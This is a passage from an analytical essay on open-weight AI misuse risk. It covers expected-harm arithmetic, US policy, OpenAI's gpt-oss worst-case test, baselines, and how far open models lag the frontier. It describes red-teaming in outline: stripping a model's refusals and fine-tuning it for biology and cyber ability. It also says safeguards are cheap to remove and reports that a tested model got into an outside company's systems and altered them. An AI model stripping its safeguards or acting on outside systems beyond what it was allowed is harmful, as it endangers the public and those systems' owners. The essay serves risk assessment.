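The fourth argument is that when an attack could kill millions of people, a small increase in its probability matters. The formula for added harm shows when this is right. The table compares a release's effect on two kinds of attack, again with invented figures.

| | Small poisoning | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 1 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
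| Deaths if an attempt succeeds | 5 | 10 million |
| Added deaths a year, on average | 10 | 100 |

The pandemic accounts for most of the expected harm, even though there are 200 times fewer attempts and the rise in the chance of success is a thousand times smaller, because the harm from a success is larger by a much greater factor. Its tiny probability is therefore not a good reason to dismiss it. In almost every year the release would cause no pandemic deaths, so a run of years without such deaths would be poor evidence that the release was safe.

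But the result depends on the size of the rise in probability, which nobody can measure. If the true rise were one in ten million, the pandemic would add one death a year on average and the poisonings would matter more. A trial would need more than two million people in each group to detect a rise from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000 with the usual statistical reliability. JASON, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that nobody can validate predictive models of rare events that have not occurred, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

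The panel saw a possible way round this, which is to assume that rare events lie on a continuum with common ones and extrapolate. On that basis it put the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 at about 7% over ten years. A new technology that changes what attackers can do could make such an estimate too high or too low. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics of catastrophe forecasts who disclaim expertise in AI, recommends examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind seemingly precise figures. That seems right here, because the third row of the table is much easier to fill in than the second.

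The argument becomes one against publishing anything if any increase at all is enough. A virology textbook presumably raises the chance of a pandemic by some amount, and so do search engines and university courses. To avoid this conclusion, one has to compare the added harm with the benefit. Suppose that a release would save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. With one attempt a year and 10 million deaths per success, the harm exceeds the benefit only if the chance of success rises by more than

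1,000 ÷ (1 × 10,000,000) = 1 in 10,000

The rise of one in 100,000 in the table would then not justify withholding the model, despite the 100 expected deaths. If the harm is human extinction and all future generations count as victims, the threshold falls almost to zero, and both the model and the textbook fail the test.

Small chances of benefit have to count too. An open model might also raise by one in 100,000 the chance that somebody develops a treatment in time to stop a pandemic, which could offset the added risk of harm. The argument therefore requires a reason to expect more harm than help, and Amodei's claim that attackers can move much faster than vaccine makers is one. The balance between harm and help is less clear in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's staff investigate a break-in at the company, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that this doesn't show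 public weights would have prevented the break-in.

Overreacting to a small chance of disaster can also do great harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, an article first published in CTC Sentinel (2026), recounts how fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States to invade Iraq. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians, while terrorists over the next two decades produced only crude weapons. The article nevertheless argues that AI and synthetic biology may make the old fear realistic. One reason it gives is that the warnings now come from AI executives instead of politicians. This is weak evidence, because executives have interests of their own.

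Gopal and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems by asking for a threshold instead of treating every increase in risk as decisive. They observe that societies don't share access to nuclear reactors, even though outsiders might improve the designs. In 2023 they thought that AI models had arguably not reached the point where unrestricted access did more harm than good. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance, with premiums that depend on the model's biological abilities. An insurer would still have to estimate a risk that can't be measured, but it would lose money if its estimate were badly wrong.

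### Tomorrow's models

Gopal and colleagues wrote that "future models will" reach that threshold. The final argument is that a study finding little uplift describes the models it tested, and developers keep releasing better ones. Casper and colleagues note that closed developers have reported approaching critical levels of risk, and infer that open-weight models could soon cross them. If open models follow closed ones at a steady lag, anyone will later be able to download the abilities of today's closed models without their safeguards. Casper expected an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of two leading closed models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by around Christmas 2026.

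SecureBio, the biosecurity group where several of Gopal's co-authors had worked, issued the corresponding warning about biology in July 2026. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), SecureBio told policymakers to prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment.

This argument is a good reason not to rely indefinitely on old studies, especially the reviews of 2023 and 2024 models that sceptics cite. It gives less reason to predict a large effect, because higher scores on a biology test need not lead to more successful experiments. It can also become impossible to refute if its supporters respond to each study that finds little effect by saying the next model will be dangerous. A forecast that specifies a date and an ability, as Casper's does, avoids this problem.

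### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei's 27 July 2026 post for Anthropic is more moderate than much of the dispute around it suggests. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs users nothing beyond the computing power to run them. His first concern is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, which he thinks is a danger whether or not they publish the weights. Misuse is his second. He opposes banning US businesses from using Chinese open models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

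He wants three other measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

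Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares Amodei's concern, takes a harder line. He headed a section of his newsletter with the claim that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this". Amodei leaves the question of their safety to testing, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules as a possible way to make open weights safer.

Axios reports that critics including David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business from free competitors. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield US companies from competition, but says "that has never been my goal". Outsiders can't verify his motive, but he rejects a ban, the measure that would protect Anthropic most directly. The restrictions he favors on chips and distillation would still slow some of its competitors. Gopal and colleagues,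 who don't sell models, reached similar conclusions about misuse. They described themselves as makers of open-source software who "profoundly regret these findings".

The commercial question remains even if every developer faces the same tests. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and monitoring and try again. An open-weight developer can retrain the model or remove some of its knowledge, but if that doesn't work, it can only keep the weights private. A testing rule that never mentions openness could therefore stop the most capable open releases. Whether that would be justified depends on how much those releases add to what attackers already have.

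## The view that each release must be tested against what is already available

Some researchers and officials think the risk added by open-weight models can only be assessed one model at a time. They would measure the worst that a capable attacker could do with a model and compare it with what the attacker could do already.

On this view, a model's marginal risk depends on what it adds to what is already available, which can't be judged from its openness or its lag alone. Most open-weight models can't help much with a serious attack. A model one month behind the frontier adds no marginal risk if an equally capable open-weight model came out the week before, but one that is a year behind may still be the first that anyone can download and use to troubleshoot virology experiments.

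Özcan and colleagues say developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution puts it on whoever wants a restriction. Many test results will be inconclusive, so as many outcomes may depend on who bears the burden of proof as on the test results.

### US policy since 2024

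The US government took an early version of this position in July 2024, in NTIA's report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open-weight models nor ruled out restricting them later. It advised the government to leave existing models alone and prepare to act on future ones.

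NTIA proposed that officials collect evidence, decide in advance which indicators and thresholds matter, and restrict access or take other measures if a model crossed them. It also wanted them to track how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. It expected that delay to be months or years, so tests of closed models could give early warning.

NTIA also saw a weakness in waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that a restriction is needed might arrive only after developers have released models with the dangerous ability. Monitoring can then help only with later models.

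In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that led to the report. In June 2026 he signed another, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement, and its testing provisions don't cover biological or chemical weapons.

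Officials then decided to leave open-weight models out of the scheme, three people familiar with the policy told Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Citing US media, Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply. These reports are hard to check because the government has not published the framework. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

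A review of frontier models should decide which models to exempt by their measured ability, not by whether their weights are public. Such a review has some reason to skip weaker models, and Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best American closed models. But MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems and altered them during cybersecurity testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from tests for that reason.

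On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to risk reviews and third-party evaluations, and to internal controls that extend to biological and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration has kept promoting open weights. On 24 November, a White House official told Reuters that its policy had long been "strong support" for them, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports. Officials have discussed making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models but have not restricted those models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

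### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The main worked example of such a test is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about the risk from an attacker who removes the refusals first.

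Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain it extensively. To simulate this attacker, the team first produced a version that almost never refused, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The biology version practised answering specialist questions and using a web browser, and the cyber version practised on 264 hacking puzzles.

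They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared them with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

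| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
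| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Higher than the rivals, by a statistically significant margin |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The test with unpublished protocols comes closest to measuring tacit knowledge. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory and could not find online, then added errors for others to diagnose. The final test used 52 such procedures, and 12 other experts took it to provide a human baseline.

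Human scores also show how hard the other biology tests were. Experts scored about 20% on the test with written answers. The retrained gpt-oss beat them, while the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. On the test about errors in published protocols, strong experts scored 54%. The retrained model scored lower, even though the team had trained it specifically for this kind of work.

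Retraining helped much less in cybersecurity than in biology. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, but gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, and browsing rarely helped it solve them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

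Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open-weight models. It might add a small amount of new biological capability, but it did not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI took these findings into account when it decided to publish the weights.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. They did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little, but it also makes the size of any real difference hard to judge. On the unpublished protocols, gpt-oss beat its rivals even before retraining, so the extra training cannot explain its whole lead there.

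Other limitations, by contrast, may have led the team to underestimate what gpt-oss could do. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data, so a well-funded attacker might get further.

The comparison with o3 also assumes that attackers could get around its safeguards. In biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. The better o3's safeguards worked, the more gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get. The comparison with open-weight models avoids this problem, but the team made it only for biology. In cybersecurity, they showed that gpt-oss was weak, and weaker than o3, but not whether it was better than the open models attackers already had.

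These tests also measure models, not people using them, and most are harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back. OpenAI had an interest in the result too, although working with SecureBio brought some outside scrutiny. SecureBio did not assess Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the analysis was complete. The baseline had risen before OpenAI published the study.

### A baseline that rises with every release

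NTIA had also defined marginal risk so that the baseline moves with each release. The definition counts only risks beyond those of weights that are already public. NTIA warned that it is unwise to release an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist, but a developer who considers only marginal risk can always cite the last release to justify the next.

In the earlier example, ten small releases together doubled an attacker's chance of success. The table shows another ten releases, also with invented figures, but here the steps get bigger. The rule permits any open-weight model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 20% compared with the best already available. Each new model raises it by 15%, and people attempt the attack 200 times a year.

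| Release | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.100% | 0.20 | – | – |
| 1st | 0.115% | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4th | 0.175% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5th | 0.201% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10th | 0.405% | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

Every release passes, but after the tenth an attacker is about four times as likely to succeed as at the start. The tenth release adds more than three times as much risk as the first, because a limit set as a percentage of the baseline allows larger increases as the baseline rises.

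Real baselines can move quickly. In July 2026 two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested open-weight models on a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, which they considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, reached step 11 on average, and the newer Kimi K3 reached step 17, according to TechInformed. If a third developer had then finished a model that averaged 18 steps, it could have described the model as seven steps ahead of the best open weights in early July, or one step ahead at the end of the month. (The steps differ in difficulty, so these gaps are only a rough guide.)

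The usual reply is that refusing a release achieves nothing if an equally capable model is already available. An attacker will download the existing model instead, while everyone else loses the new model's benefits. I think this is clearly right when the two models are equally capable.

This argument is less convincing for a series like the one in the table, where each model improves on the one before. Withholding any one of them would have prevented some harm, at least until another developer released an equally capable model.

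A release can also speed up the next one, because other developers can build on published weights. The Straits Times notes, for example, that Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. A developer that treats its rivals' future models as inevitable may therefore overlook its own contribution to them.

One remedy is to keep the baseline constant. In the invented series, a regulator could compare every model with the original 0.1% chance of success and refuse any that more than doubled it. The first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. If every developer followed the rule, the chance would stay at 0.175% instead of rising to 0.405%.

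Wallace and colleagues come close to this proposal. They want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that small increases don't add up to a high or critical level of risk from open models unnoticed. A capability threshold such as OpenAI's High is an absolute test because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a model. In July 2025, a month before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI had already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. An open-weight model that later matched ChatGPT Agent would cross the threshold even if it were barely better than the previous open model.

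A fixed limit can seem unfair to the developer who reaches it. The fourth and fifth releases in the table add almost the same amount of risk, but only the fifth fails, largely because of risk that other developers added. Someone also has to choose the baseline year, and the tests can't show which year is right. A 2023 baseline would leave much less room for new releases than a 2026 one.

A fixed baseline also doesn't overcome the reply about equal models. If one company ignores the limit and publishes the fifth model, withholding an identical sixth prevents no attacks. Comparison with the fixed baseline still shows that open models have become too dangerous, but comparing the sixth model with those already available shows that withholding it won't help. At that point, effort is better spent on defences. Wallace and colleagues call for investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber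 threats, partly because they expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level.

### Who can apply the tests

Developers are best placed to test their own models before release, but they don't follow a common standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight series without publicly assessing it against the company's own safety framework. Other developers are more careful. Z.AI, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished testing.

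Governments can test models from other countries, but they often do so late. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 sooner. Four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, they reported that the model's safeguards failed to block offensive cyber operations (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). But neither agency has authority over a Chinese company.

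Outsiders also can't easily run the kind of worst-case test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss until they have a model's weights, because the test involves retraining the model. A government that wants such a test before release therefore needs the developer's cooperation.

The US government has much more power over an American company's closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company cannot switch off weights that people have already downloaded.

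MacCarthy wants the United States to test open-weight models and ban those that fail. He answers the objection that a ban would stop only legitimate users by arguing that laws against guns and copyright infringement are useful even though some people break them. He adds that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that US law applies to the companies that provide these services.

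This argument is more persuasive for very large models. NTIA observed that large models are more likely to need commercial data centres, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. But NTIA noted that the French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A ban would probably stop many amateurs from using a large model but do much less to stop a foreign state or a well-funded gang with its own hardware.

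MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are the main gap. He thinks closing it would take cooperation with China, as does Amodei, who wants mandatory testing worldwide. MacCarthy suggests making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. The Chinese rules that Özcan and colleagues reviewed in 2025 apply to both open and closed models, but mainly concern issues like content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They also found that a voluntary code in the European Union encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because monitoring is so difficult afterwards.

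An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users towards Chinese models. This is an objection to a general ban, and another Just Security article recommends a "model-by-model approach" instead of broad export controls. But a strict American test would also push users towards Chinese models whenever an American model failed it and an equally capable Chinese one was available.

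Testing could also lead to more open releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading US developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The proposal works only if some models are good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish. The institute thinks such models are possible but concedes that the range of them may be narrow. That range will shrink as Chinese models improve, unless developers learn to hold back the dangerous abilities without losing the useful ones.

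## How far open models trail, and what they can already do

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from three to ten months. They vary partly because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in some kinds of work than in others, and partly because people measure the gap in different ways.

### Counting the months

To measure the lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests, find the closed model that the best open one has just matched, and count the months between them. The result can depend heavily on what they count as a match and which dates they use.

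The best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. That threshold is generous to open models, and the average gap would grow to six months if the open model's main score had to be higher.

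The length of the lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Two older closed models had similar scores, with GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, from mid-November 2025, at 153.5. The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release, but five months if counted from the day Gemini 3 Pro moved the frontier above Kimi K2.6's level. Epoch uses the second method, and because these scores are uncertain by several points, its 5% rule may make the lag even shorter.

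For misuse, the first way of counting is often more informative. If GPT-5 had a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked, people could get it only through a closed service for the whole eight months, regardless of when a better closed model came out.

AISI, the British institute, compares release dates and looks only at cyber ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from puzzles a data analyst could solve to problems that require more than ten years' security experience. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

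CAISI, the American body, tested GLM-5.2 in software, science, mathematics and cybersecurity. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. The table uses the models' release dates to show how many months GLM-5.2 trailed each one.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
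| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber, all tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
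| Epoch's cyber index | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank. Both can be true if open-weight developers have recently made more progress in coding and security than in other areas. CAISI's results fit this explanation, since the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched in cyber was newer than the one it matched overall.

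All these estimates measure the lag behind closed models that open ones have already matched. Nobody can yet measure the lag behind a closed model that no open one has matched. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If they take a year to do so, the lag for the most worrying abilities will have been a year, longer than every estimate from the summer of 2026.

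### Why the estimates differ

Open models trail further on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks but nearly seven on the simulated network, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier in cyber. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or loses track of a long plan.

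The security company Irregular found the same pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 performed in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but was less reliable. On one set of long attack scenarios, it often got through the early stages but no further, and it solved none of the scenarios. Measuring the lag on short tasks therefore probably makes open-weight models look closer to carrying out a whole attack than they are.

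Public tests can also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train a model on a public test, by accident or on purpose, and they tune their models to do well on the tests that customers look up. CAISI's software results suggest how much this may matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so leaked answers may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench. But Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

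One analysis of 17 benchmarks put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. If so, public tests understate the lag by almost half. Epoch AI says its index may understate the gap for this reason. An attack on a real organisation is more like a private test, because nobody could have trained the model on that organisation's network. This is a reason to give the longer estimates more weight when assessing misuse.

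Some private results may understate what open-weight models can do, however. Testers often run these models on rented machines or through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original. CAISI checked for this by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores on its own copy of GLM-5.2.

The lag also looks longer when testers make little effort to bring out everything an open-weight model can do. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Developers' own evaluations rarely make up for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed evaluation practices for models that anyone can modify, then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's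 main criteria, and most met none.

The underestimate is probably larger in biology than in cybersecurity, since retraining improved gpt-oss much more in biology.

The last difficulty is that closed developers don't always release their best models, as Epoch AI notes, so open models trail the best existing models by more than they trail the released ones. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to only a few partners. It scored 57% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Unreleased models matter for estimating how much warning defenders get, but attackers can't use them, so they don't belong in the baseline for measuring what a new open-weight model adds to the risk.

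Developers can also delay the release of open-weight models. Z.AI planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The evidence suggests that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models were about half a year behind the frontier in cybersecurity. They were probably closer on short, well-defined tasks and further behind on long attacks.

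### What is known about biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Evidence on biology is thinner, and much of it concerns whether models will answer dangerous questions, not whether their answers are good.

The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (biology that could serve either medicine or weapons).

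CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several other models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. The test measures only compliance and detail, so a long, confident but wrong answer scores the same as a useful one. CAISI's closest test of biological knowledge was a set of science olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 answered 75% of them correctly, and the three closed models answered between 79% and 83%. The gap is small, but olympiad problems have little to do with making a pathogen.

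The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to the point, because it asks difficult questions about virology that experts themselves often get wrong. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for several open-weight models, including the company's own:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Beam | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5% |
| Expert virologists, as Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 | 22.1% |

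All four models scored more than twice as high as the experts, so open-weight models probably know more than a patient beginner could look up. But Reflection AI says the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Kimi K3 scored no higher than Kimi K2.6, which came out three months earlier, so a better general model does not always do better on this virology test.

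RAND researchers have directly tested open-weight models for biological risk. In an interview RAND published, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said her team had found the models' capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models" and their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. She gave no scores and didn't say how many months the models lag, so "quite comparable" could cover a gap of several months.

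Guerra called getting information out of a model "one small step" on the long path to an attack, and did not conclude that someone with such a model could build a weapon. She added that testing the risk along that whole path is really hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. Earlier, in August 2026, she told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

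Question-and-answer tests don't measure whether a model can use specialised biological software, such as programs that help design proteins. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could manage the first interactions with such tools, which might let people with less expertise use them. They recommended further tests of whether agents can design things with the tools. If biology resembles cybersecurity, open-weight models will be further behind on this kind of extended work than on answering questions, but that resemblance is not a safe assumption.

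### Have open models reached the 2025 thresholds?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Many people who worry about open weights build an argument on these decisions:

1. By mid-2025 some closed models were good enough at biology that their developers could not rule out dangerous help.
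2. Open-weight models have since become equally good at it.
3. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, or download a copy from someone who has.
4. So the ability that worried the developers is now available without the safeguards they thought it needed.

The third step is the best supported. RAND's team found that removing safeguards is cheap, and AISI's testers met few refusals even from unmodified models. Some open-weight developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Beam, for example, refuses or redirects 88.9% of them in Reflection AI's tests, but users can undo such training.

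The second step is harder to establish. Open-weight models passed Claude Opus 4 long ago on Epoch AI's general index. Opus 4 scores 143.4, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that came out two months later scores 145.8 and Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. But small differences on this index don't mean much. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 was slightly ahead of Opus 4 in the October 2025 edition, by 139.6 to 138.3, and slightly behind it in the 2026 edition, by 142.2 to 143.4, although neither model had changed. Kimi K2.6's lead of eight points is therefore much more convincing than Qwen3's lead of two.

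General ability is also a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a biology threshold. On Wallace and colleagues' written questions about biological threats, Qwen3 was about level with the retrained gpt-oss and behind o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High threshold. So a model that outscored Opus 4 on a general index did worse in biology than one that OpenAI considered safe enough for ordinary safeguards. Either the two companies set their thresholds at different levels, or the index says little about biology, or both. (The team did not retrain Qwen3, so its score may be too low.)

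By late 2026 the evidence for the second step is better. The open-weight models are much stronger, they outscore experts on difficult virology questions, and both RAND and SaferAI put them close to the frontier in biology. I think the best of them probably now match the closed models of mid-2025 at answering biology questions and helping to troubleshoot experiments. To confirm this, someone would need to run the developers' own 2025 tests on the open models with their refusals removed.

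Even if all three steps hold, they show only that open models might be dangerous, because "could not rule out" describes the developers' uncertainty rather than measured harm. Suppose a company applies stronger safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model could seriously help a novice make a weapon. An open-weight model that matches the closed one could then have as little as a 10% chance of being dangerous. People who say that open models have "crossed the threshold for bioweapons" often treat that chance as a certainty.

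A 10% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic is still serious, and a developer who thought it justified filters and monitoring can't consistently ignore it when an open-weight model has the same ability. But filters cost a closed developer some money and annoy some legitimate biologists, while an open-weight developer may have to withhold the model altogether. Someone could reasonably think that a 10% chance justifies using filters but not withholding a model.

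The lack of known mass-casualty attacks using open-weight models is only slightly reassuring. These models may have reached the 2025 level as recently as spring 2026, and attackers may need years to prepare a biological weapon.

### What it takes to run one

The strongest open-weight models are free to download, but they need a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, a common level of compression, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least

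2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips

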